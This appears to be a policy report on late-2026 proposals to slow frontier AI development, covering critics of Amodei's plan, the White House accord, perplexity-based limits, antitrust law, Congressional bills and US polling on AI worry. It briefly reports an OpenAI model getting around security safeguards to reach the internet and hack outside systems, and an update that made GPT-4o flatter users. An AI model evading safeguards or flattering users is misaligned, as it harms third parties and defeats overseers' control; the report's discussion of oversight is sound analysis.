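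The seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price (Inquisitr, *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026). They would keep about $28 billion, or $4 billion each on average. The pledge weakens the suspicion that they are simply after money, but they still have reason to care about the share price, since a higher price means more for both their charities and themselves.

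### Who would make the companies slow down?

The political scientist Dave Karpf took the planned share sale as a sign that Amodei's concern, though genuine, came second to his commercial ambitions. "He is not worried enough to delay going public," Karpf wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and concluded that the public therefore should not rely on the companies to restrain themselves.

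Delaying the share sale would not in itself have made Anthropic's models safer, because by the end of September the company had enough cash and credit to keep developing them at full speed as a private firm. Karpf's complaint is more useful as a test of how much Amodei would give up for his beliefs. Going public also adds shareholders who expect growth, which is the pressure Altman said he wanted to avoid.

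Karpf made a more damaging criticism of the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Banks listen to supervisors, Karpf replied, because the government requires the supervision and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators invited by a company have no such power. He also asked who would pay them. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator earning $80,000 would have a good reason to apply for a job at the company under inspection and to avoid annoying it. If evaluators earned as much as the staff, the money would probably come from people with a stake in Anthropic. Karpf thought the arrangement would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron, more than it would resemble bank supervision.

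He quoted another critic, SE Gyges, who wrote that METR had "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". The investigation at OpenAI supports part of this, since the company chose to invite the investigators and decided what they would examine. But the investigators still published a long account of a serious failure, and they wrote that, apart from the removals they disclosed, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. So inspectors without legal powers can inform the public as long as the company keeps letting them in.

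Karpf was less fair when he wrote that Amodei wanted people to trust the industry to regulate itself. Amodei asked governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory. On the day the essay was published, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and allow unsafe ones to be blocked, which could include Anthropic's own. Karpf replied that Amodei supports only rules that favour Anthropic, because the company already does much of what those rules would require. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya went further and said the essay made the case for concentrating "enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic".

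An equal slowdown would help whichever company was ahead by keeping the others from catching up. By Karpf's account, Anthropic was winning the race. Yet Altman endorsed the plan within hours, even though, if Karpf was right, it would have kept his company behind Anthropic. His endorsement weakens the claim that the plan served Anthropic alone, though both companies might gain from rules that hold back smaller rivals.

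Late that Saturday night David Sacks, who had left the Trump administration, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop".

Sacks's test would be unfair to a company on its own. A company that believed its rivals would carry on could have sincere reasons for refusing to slow down, and Anthropic had already written in February that it would not promise to delay if a close rival had weak safety measures. But Sacks challenged two leading companies whose chief executives had just agreed with each other in public, so neither would have had to act alone. Altman then said that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before acting on safety, which removed one possible excuse.

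Amodei answered the charge of self-interest by describing the race to the top. He wrote that Anthropic had tried to show that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that its rivals would have to compete on safety. He said it had kept calling for regulation even when people accused it of hype or regulatory capture. Altman matched the promise of embedded evaluators two and a half hours after the essay appeared, a good example of the competition Amodei had described.

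Companies can easily copy a rival's use of evaluators, however, because evaluators cost little and improve a company's reputation. But a company that copies a rival's slower pace loses sales to companies that don't. The race to the top is therefore least likely to work for pacing. Amodei implicitly accepts this in his plan, which relies on agreements and laws for the steps that would slow development.

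### How much of a lead there is to spend

Sacks and others in Silicon Valley argued the same Saturday that a slowdown would let China catch up. Berkowitz agreed that no one in China was having similar doubts. The objection does not fit well with Sacks's dare, because companies that accepted the dare would be doing what he said would help China. It is still a serious problem for Amodei, who had raised it himself. He wrote that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead and create a significant risk to national security.

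This limit may leave less than the extra year or two he hoped for. If American companies were nine months ahead, they could delay by at most nine months before Chinese developers caught up. To get the rest, they would need China to slow down too, or the United States to lengthen the lead. Heck sought a longer lead when she called on the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China. That could provide more time, but it might also make Chinese leaders less willing to cooperate on the speed limit.

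Amodei replied that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage and could greatly improve safety. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Their position is strongest if self-improving AI is as dangerous as they say, because a country gains nothing by winning the race with a system it can't control. Someone who thinks that danger is remote will reasonably give more weight to competition with China.

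### Slow down or stop

Others thought Amodei's plan far too weak. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He wrote that Amodei was proposing to slow down to about 50, when the driver needed to stop the car. In a second essay, Amodei offered to wait 14 days before using new frontier models for capabilities research. Häggström then revised the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (December 2026).

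Amodei opposes stopping AI development partly because people would lose its benefits. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and wrote that his own father had died of an illness that became curable a few years later. He also thinks that if careful developers refuse to build the technology, only authoritarian governments will have it. A worldwide ban would address the second objection, but it would need even more of the cooperation from China that he considers so hard to get.

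The two men also disagree about how much warning there will be. A car at 50 km/h needs less than a third of the braking distance it needs at 90, so slowing down helps a great deal if the driver can see even a short way ahead, but only postpones the fall if the driver can see nothing. The Hugging Face incident partly supports each of them. It gave a warning while the damage was still small, as Amodei's plan requires. But OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening, and slowing down gives a company time to react only if it can detect the danger.

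## What followed the call: a voluntary accord, new models and rival proposals (September to December 2026)

In the twelve weeks after the September statements, OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed training new models, and outside evaluators started work inside Anthropic. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept releasing stronger models, and no company accepted a binding limit on its pace.

### The White House accord

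On 29 September President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The company leaders were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and that day he ordered federal agencies to adopt it.

The text takes up one page, with the signatures on another. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of controls and audits, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

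1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

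These layers could have helped with the Hugging Face attack. A separate team testing OpenAI's controls might have discovered beforehand that the company could miss such an attack. A permanent outside auditor would have had more time than the investigators OpenAI let in afterwards. OpenAI already had a board-level safety committee that could halt releases, so that part of the accord called for little change at the company.

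None of the layers limits how fast a company develops AI. This probably made signing the accord easier for Zuckerberg and Huang, who had both objected to the September call for a slowdown.

The accord also has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no penalty for breaking it and noted that companies could apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor, never publish the report and still comply. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and the text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law.

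Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility". OpenAI launched several products on the day of the signing, including a new personal assistant. The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, some of OpenAI's staff had seen the danger, and better monitoring would not have helped unless someone could make the executives listen.

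### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic has kept its September promise to let outside inspectors in. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that by the end of November the company was working with METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which had "employee-like access" to its models. The arrangement is still voluntary, so it does not resolve Dave Karpf's objection that evaluators without legal powers depend on the company's goodwill.

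Altman made the same promise for OpenAI on 12 September, but there is less evidence that the company has acted on it. Press coverage of the two companies' announcements on 30 November names evaluators at Anthropic and none at OpenAI. OpenAI has been more open about its models' progress, publishing internal measurements of it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee, who posts as Tenobrus, praising the company for releasing "an absolutely incredible amount of data".

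Evaluators could eventually make a slowdown easier to agree on. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm is more willing to stop when it can quickly see that its rival has stopped too. But an evaluator can provide that assurance only if the company it evaluates lets it share its findings with the rival.

### An autumn of releases

OpenAI did delay training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The delay was a response to a specific incident, so it is weak evidence that the September statements had changed the company's general approach.

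Customers saw no slowdown. The main models of the period were:

| Date in 2026 | Company | Model |
|---|---|---|
| By September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra |
| By late October | Google | Gemini 4 Argon |
| 28 October | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon, for selected users |
| By 18 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |
| By 18 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| 18 November | Google | Gemini 4 Neon |
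| November | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.2 |

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. Demis Hassabis had endorsed the direction of Amodei's plan in September, but Google's release schedule shows no sign of restraint.

However, the number of releases is a poor measure of how fast capabilities are growing. Companies release cheaper, smaller or more specialised versions as well as stronger ones. Neon ranked only third on Artificial Analysis's overall index, and it appealed mainly because it was about as good a coding agent as Claude Fable 5.2 at half the cost per task. Carbon, by contrast, took first place with a score nine points above Argon's. A company could also split one large improvement across four releases, or save up a year's progress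 for a single launch.

Some of the models released in October and November were also probably well into development before Amodei published his September essay. A decision that autumn to delay training would mainly affect products released in 2027, so the release record is a poor test of whether the companies meant what they said.

Measuring each company's strongest models, including unreleased ones, on the same test at known dates would give better evidence of acceleration. If scores rose by 10 points in one half-year and 20 in the next, progress on that test would have sped up. The scores would also need to stay well away from the test's minimum and maximum, because scores often rise steeply once models can answer the typical question and flatten when only a few hard ones remain.

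Some evidence of acceleration comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic said in the autumn that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, and on 29 November Google DeepMind attributed Gemini's leap in performance to self-improvement, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Both claims could impress investors, but Anthropic's is also awkward for the company because its safety framework requires it, under some conditions, to delay models that can greatly accelerate AI progress.

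### OpenAI's proposal: limits measured by perplexity

Any agreement on pace needs a way to measure progress. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts text, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures would give competitors a clearer view of its progress, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it.

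A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. To calculate perplexity, researchers take text the model has not seen in training and record the probability, *p*, that it gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of *N* tokens,

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*<sub>N</sub>) / *N*,

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. Suppose a model gives the four correct tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Its log-perplexity is 1.04 and its perplexity is about 2.8, which means that it was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among 2.8 equally likely options. If it had given every correct token a probability of 1/2, its log-perplexity would have been 0.69 and its perplexity 2. Lower is better.

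overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) summarises OpenAI's figures. The right-hand column converts them, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms as in the formula above.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
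| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | about 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

OpenAI measured these values on its internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). The differences look small because they are averages. Much of any program consists of punctuation and repeated names that even a weak model can predict, so large gains on the difficult tokens may move the average only slightly. OpenAI also reported that this measure accelerated steeply during 2026. That is closer to the evidence needed than a count of releases, although outsiders cannot repeat the test on OpenAI's private code.

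On 30 November, Altman and Brockman built a policy on this idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and wanted developers to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

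In practice, companies might agree not to train a model below a log-perplexity of 0.70 until they had shown that they could control their existing models, then repeat the process at 0.65. Altman wrote on X that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increased and as human capabilities grew (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. His criticism is fair if the companies themselves decide when the safeguards are good enough, because they could raise the limit whenever it got in their way, but it is too harsh if an independent body decides.

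Perplexity also does not measure ability "relative to people". Language models were better than humans at predicting the next token years ago, when they were much worse at most useful work. Someone would have to work out which perplexity corresponds to which abilities, and that relationship may change as training methods improve.

### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but raised three objections to relying on perplexity.

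First, perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. It mainly reflects pre-training, but companies also improve models through reinforcement learning and by letting them reason at length before answering. OpenAI accepts part of this point, saying that such reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

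Second, Kaplan thought the measure would be easy to game. Companies usually want good scores, but under a limit they would want their models to look weaker. A company might leave out training data that resembled the test and add it later. Companies would also have to agree on a shared test, because some kinds of text are easier to predict than others and models divide text into tokens differently. OpenAI's source code could not serve as that test unless OpenAI gave it to its competitors.

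Third, a limit on perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which it would not restrict. This could make the limit ineffective and models less safe. Reinforcement learning can reward behaviour that developers do not want, as it did in the update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

The main alternative is a limit on computing power, which would not capture progress that comes from using computers more efficiently. Tenobrus thought perplexity was a much better guide because much of the recent acceleration seemed to come from such efficiency gains. Mowshowitz called perplexity a good candidate for one such metric. Kaplan's objections are strong against using perplexity as the only trigger for a pause, but much weaker against publishing it alongside tests of dangerous abilities.

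### Amodei's five principles

Hours before Altman and Brockman's essay appeared, Amodei published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which he asks Congress for a law based on five principles. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI* that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents |
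| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block releases and internal training |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside inspectors with employee-like access, similar to bank supervisors |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | A waiting period before a much more capable model can help build the next one |
| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment past set levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security |

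The largest addition since Amodei's September essay is the waiting period, which he suggested might last 60 to 90 days. Anthropic began with a shorter version. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though safety and security staff can use it.

A simple calculation shows when such a wait matters. Suppose the next model would take 120 days of research with existing tools, and the company keeps using those tools during the wait:

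| Effect of the new model on research speed | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as fast | 80 days | 85 days | 100 days |
| 10 times as fast | 12 days | 25 days | 66 days |

Anthropic's wait would make little difference at modest research speeds. If AI made research ten times as fast, even a 14-day wait would roughly double the time between models, and a 60-day wait would make it more than five times as long. The rule works best against the runaway acceleration that Amodei fears. But if 60 to 90 days is the right length for everyone, a 14-day wait is mostly a demonstration. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) described the difference as a sign of investor pressure to keep up in the race. Amodei said the wait might get longer.

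Anthropic also postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Separately, it paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and restricted its own staff's use of one model. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay and that he would extend it if progress was too slow.

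He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also estimated that they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, so the delay could use up roughly a tenth to a quarter of that lead. This is the clearest case of a company slowing down after the September statements, but Anthropic describes its measures as experiments and could end them without breaking a promise.

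Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened that day. One morning's trading cannot show why they rose, but the rise gives no support to the idea that investors will always punish caution.

Former allies were more critical of Anthropic. Nolan also reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared in November that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. On the day the company went public, more than 100 people, including its former researcher Jacob Coxon, protested outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on self-improving AI.

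### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

Anthropic could delay its own model without asking anyone, but if it had agreed with OpenAI and Google on the same delay, all three might have broken the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In 1969, for example, the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to hold back devices that reduce pollution, and they settled by promising not to do so.

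Good intentions may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public, because firms competing on price would cut corners. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, reasoning that Congress had decided competition was good for the public and that a profession could not suspend it because its members disagreed. AI companies that called their own rivalry dangerous would be making a similar argument.

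Trump's signature on the White House accord does not exempt the companies from the Sherman Act. The law does allow competitors to set technical safety standards together, provided these are not a cover for restricting competition, and to ask the government jointly for regulation. They can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. The companies could therefore use the meetings promised in the accord to agree on a shared test for dangerous abilities with little legal risk, but agreeing on a shared launch calendar would be much riskier.

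Companies are still responsible for acting on their own despite this obstacle, as Altman accepted in September, but it gives those that want a common pace a good reason to seek a law. Congress could exempt safety agreements or set the limits itself. Limits set by Congress would also bind companies that refused to join an agreement.

### Three bills in Congress

By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

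| Proposal | Main differences |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for some harm, and allows limits on the growth of capabilities |

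Schiff's bill has the strictest approval rule, because a company could not release an advanced model until the regulator agreed. If the regulator only had the power to block dangerous models, it would have to act in time. But approval before release would not prevent a model from causing damage while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's did in July. Amodei's plan also covers internal training and use.

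The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on liability and pace. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, giving a company in Hugging Face's position a clearer claim for compensation. None of Amodei's five principles mentions liability. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which no company has accepted so far. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If it became law in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, well beyond the 6 to 12 months Amodei gave in his September warning about AI agents.

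The companies differ over how much regulation they want. Amodei supports binding rules and says federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. OpenAI has also called for mandatory national requirements, but Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, the super PAC that tried to block state AI laws. These positions can be consistent, since someone may want one strict national law instead of fifty different ones, but until Congress passes that law, blocking state laws mainly reduces regulation.

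Democrats won control of Congress in November, and their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, has called AI regulation a top priority. Trump has resisted new safety rules and could veto a bill. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

### The Paris Call

International agreement has not gone beyond voluntary promises either. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

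The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta had accepted outside audits in the White House accord six weeks earlier, so they do not object to every voluntary commitment of this kind. The absence of the two governments matters more, because a promise to share alerts is most useful between the countries with the most powerful models. The two countries had made a small start elsewhere. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

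## What surveys and experiments show about the causes of public worry

Worry about AI among Americans rose sharply between the end of 2022 and the summer of 2023 and has stayed high since. ChatGPT and its first rivals reached the public in those months, which is the best evidence that the rollout caused the worry. But if it did, worry should have kept growing as the products spread, and the people and countries that use AI most should worry most. Surveys give these predictions much less support.

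### One jump, in 2023

Pew Research Center has asked Americans six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited:

| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
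| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern rose by 15 points over the whole period, and 14 of those points came between the second survey, in December 2022, and the third, in August 2023. Pew changed the wording of the question after 2021 but used the same wording in both of these surveys, so the change in wording cannot explain the 14-point rise.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 12 days before the second survey began. The chatbot had only about two million users that December, so few of Pew's respondents can have tried it, and the survey works well as a baseline. By the third survey, GPT-4 and several rival chatbots had been released. But the warnings of 2023, including the pause letter and the extinction statement, came in the same months. Pew did not ask the question between December and the end of July, so its surveys cannot show how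 much of the 14-point rise came from the products and how much from the warnings. Many people also heard about both from the news, which makes their effects even harder to separate.

Polls about extinction partly test whether executives' warnings increased public worry. On 3 April 2023, a few days after the pause letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI might cause "the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 people the same question on 20 November, after the Senate hearing and the extinction statement, 43% were. By late 2024 the figure was 36%, according to MarketingProfs. If the executives' warnings made more people fear extinction that summer, the effect had gone by November.

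This is modest evidence against the idea that the warnings had a lasting effect. Coverage of the pause letter may already have raised the April figure, and YouGov relies on an opt-in panel. The question's wording could also lead people to treat the danger as real. In 2023, YouGov tried another version that first asked how likely AI and eight other possible causes were to end humanity, and left out an earlier question about the pause.

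After the summer of 2023, generative AI products kept spreading, but general concern stayed about the same. Adoption among working-age Americans rose by about 17 points between August 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, while Pew's figure for concern moved from 51% to 52%.

People who blame the rollout can reply that the shock came at the start, when a machine that could hold a conversation suddenly appeared, and that later growth in use was less startling. They can also point out that Pew's question does not measure how worried people are, so their concern could have deepened without changing the figure.

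Opinion may also have moved more than Pew's figures suggest. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Adoption grew rapidly throughout this period, so a simple link between more AI and more worry cannot explain the fall between 2023 and 2025.

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys based on probability samples. In every one, more people held a negative view of AI than a positive one, though the level of worry depended on the question. When pollsters offered a middle answer, many people chose it.

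### Telling a change from chance

A survey's margin of error shows how far its result could plausibly be from the true figure just because of who happened to be in the sample. To compare two surveys, a reader has to combine both margins:

margin for the change = √(first margin² + second margin²).

Concern rose from 50% in Pew Research Center's June 2025 survey to 52% in its June 2026 survey, but chance could easily account for a rise that small. The 2026 survey of 3,488 adults had a margin of error of 1.8 points. The 2025 survey questioned 5,023 adults, which implies a margin of about 1.6 points, the same as for a Pew survey of almost the same size in February 2026. The margin for the change is therefore √(1.8² + 1.6²), or about 2.4 points, which is larger than the 2-point rise. Rounding adds to the doubt, because the unrounded rise could be anything from about 1 to 3 points.

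The rise in concern since 2021 is well outside the margin of error. Even if the 2021 survey had a margin as large as 3 points, the margin for the change would be √(1.8² + 3²), or about 3.5 points, and concern rose by more than four times that much.

These calculations treat the two samples as separate groups of people. Pew draws both from the same panel, and if some members answered in both years, the actual margin of error for the change would be a little smaller.

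### Young people, Democrats and jobs

The flat average since 2023 conceals large movements in opposite directions. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* gives the share who were more concerned than excited in each age group:

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
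| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every group between 2022 and 2023, which suggests a cause that reached everyone at once. Since then it has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among people aged 50 to 64, so whatever changed opinion after 2023 affected some groups much more than others.

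Jobs are a strong candidate. In August 2024, 64% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next 20 years, and by June 2026 the figure was 71%. Setting the change in each age group beside its change in general concern gives a neat pattern:

| Age | Change in share expecting fewer jobs, 2024–2026 | Change in share more concerned than excited, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
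| 18–29 | +12 points | +16 points |
| 30–49 | +8 points | +4 points |
| 65 and over | +5 points | 0 |
| 50–64 | +3 points | −9 points |

The groups fall in the same order in both columns. Four groups would match this way by chance about one time in 24, so the match is suggestive but not conclusive. It also doesn't explain why people aged 50 to 64 became slightly more pessimistic about jobs while growing less concerned about AI overall.

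Gallup found an even faster change among adults under 30, with the share who expected AI to reduce jobs over the next ten years rising from 62% in 2025 to 75% in 2026. Dario Amodei made his forecast about entry-level office work in May 2025, so his warning may have contributed. But employment had also been falling among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, so graduates who could not find work had reason to worry without his warning.

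People are much less worried about their own jobs than about jobs nationwide. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 24% of employed Americans were very or somewhat concerned in May 2023 that AI might make their job obsolete, compared with 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026.

The change by party is as large as the change by age. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. A year later, the figures were 49% for Republicans and 56% for Democrats. The national figure was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, so Republicans must have become less concerned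 as Democrats became more concerned.

The change of president in January 2025 is a better explanation for why Republicans and Democrats moved in opposite directions than AI products or warnings, which were available to supporters of both parties. President Trump has promoted the AI industry, and people tend to judge a policy partly by who is in charge of it. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* describes Democrats' greater doubt about the government's ability as new.

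Partisanship cannot explain the 2023 jump in worry, when a Democrat was president and the gap between the parties stayed about the same. The trends by age and party also partly reflect the same people, because young Americans lean towards the Democrats.

### September 2026 as a natural experiment

The September 2026 calls to slow AI development come close to a natural experiment, in which researchers compare people before and after an event outside the researchers' control changes their circumstances at a known time. The warnings arrived within a few days, and no product as novel as ChatGPT appeared alongside them. They also reached most of the public. In Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), 69% of respondents said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development.

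Reuters and the pollster Ipsos had asked one of their questions the month before. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, repeated a question from March. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked a question about the pace of AI similar to one Pew had asked in February. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports their results, and Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* gives the earlier figure.

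| View | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters) | 36%, August | 39%, 17–20 September |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55%, 19–23 March | 53%, September |
| AI is moving too quickly (Pew Research Center, then Labow) | 63%, 17–23 February | 64%, 24–28 September |

The changes are small. The Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults had a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin of error for the change between the two polls is about 4.2 points, which is larger than the rise. Still, 39% was the highest figure since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March.

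The comparison on pace is rougher, because 16% of Pew's respondents chose "not sure", while hardly anyone in the AP-NORC poll (2,140 adults, margin of error 2.9 points) was recorded as having no opinion. Some people who would have told Pew they were unsure probably told AP-NORC that the pace was about right, as a quarter of its respondents did. Even so, the figures don't suggest a large rise, and most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast seven months before its leading executives said so.

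Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The gap between this figure and YouGov's 46% from April 2023 is weak evidence that fear of extinction has risen sharply, because the questions differed. YouGov asked about the end of the human race. A threat to survival is a weaker claim, and "could potentially" makes it easier still to agree. The pollsters also recruited respondents differently, since Quinnipiac called randomly generated phone numbers.

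Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. About 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. The worry is widespread and apparently sincere, but it has little influence on what people want politicians to do first.

YouGov's surveys point to a larger change, mainly among liberals. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Because the surveys were three years apart, the September warnings may account for little of the difference. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports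 that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a survey on 18–21 September. In the spring, YouGov (2026) gave 1,099 adult citizens a list of feelings about advances in AI, and 47% chose "concerned" and 54% "cautious". The spring and autumn questions are too different to measure a change between them.

YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, a survey taken after the warnings, also found growing concern. The American election campaign is unlikely to have caused the increase in Britain.

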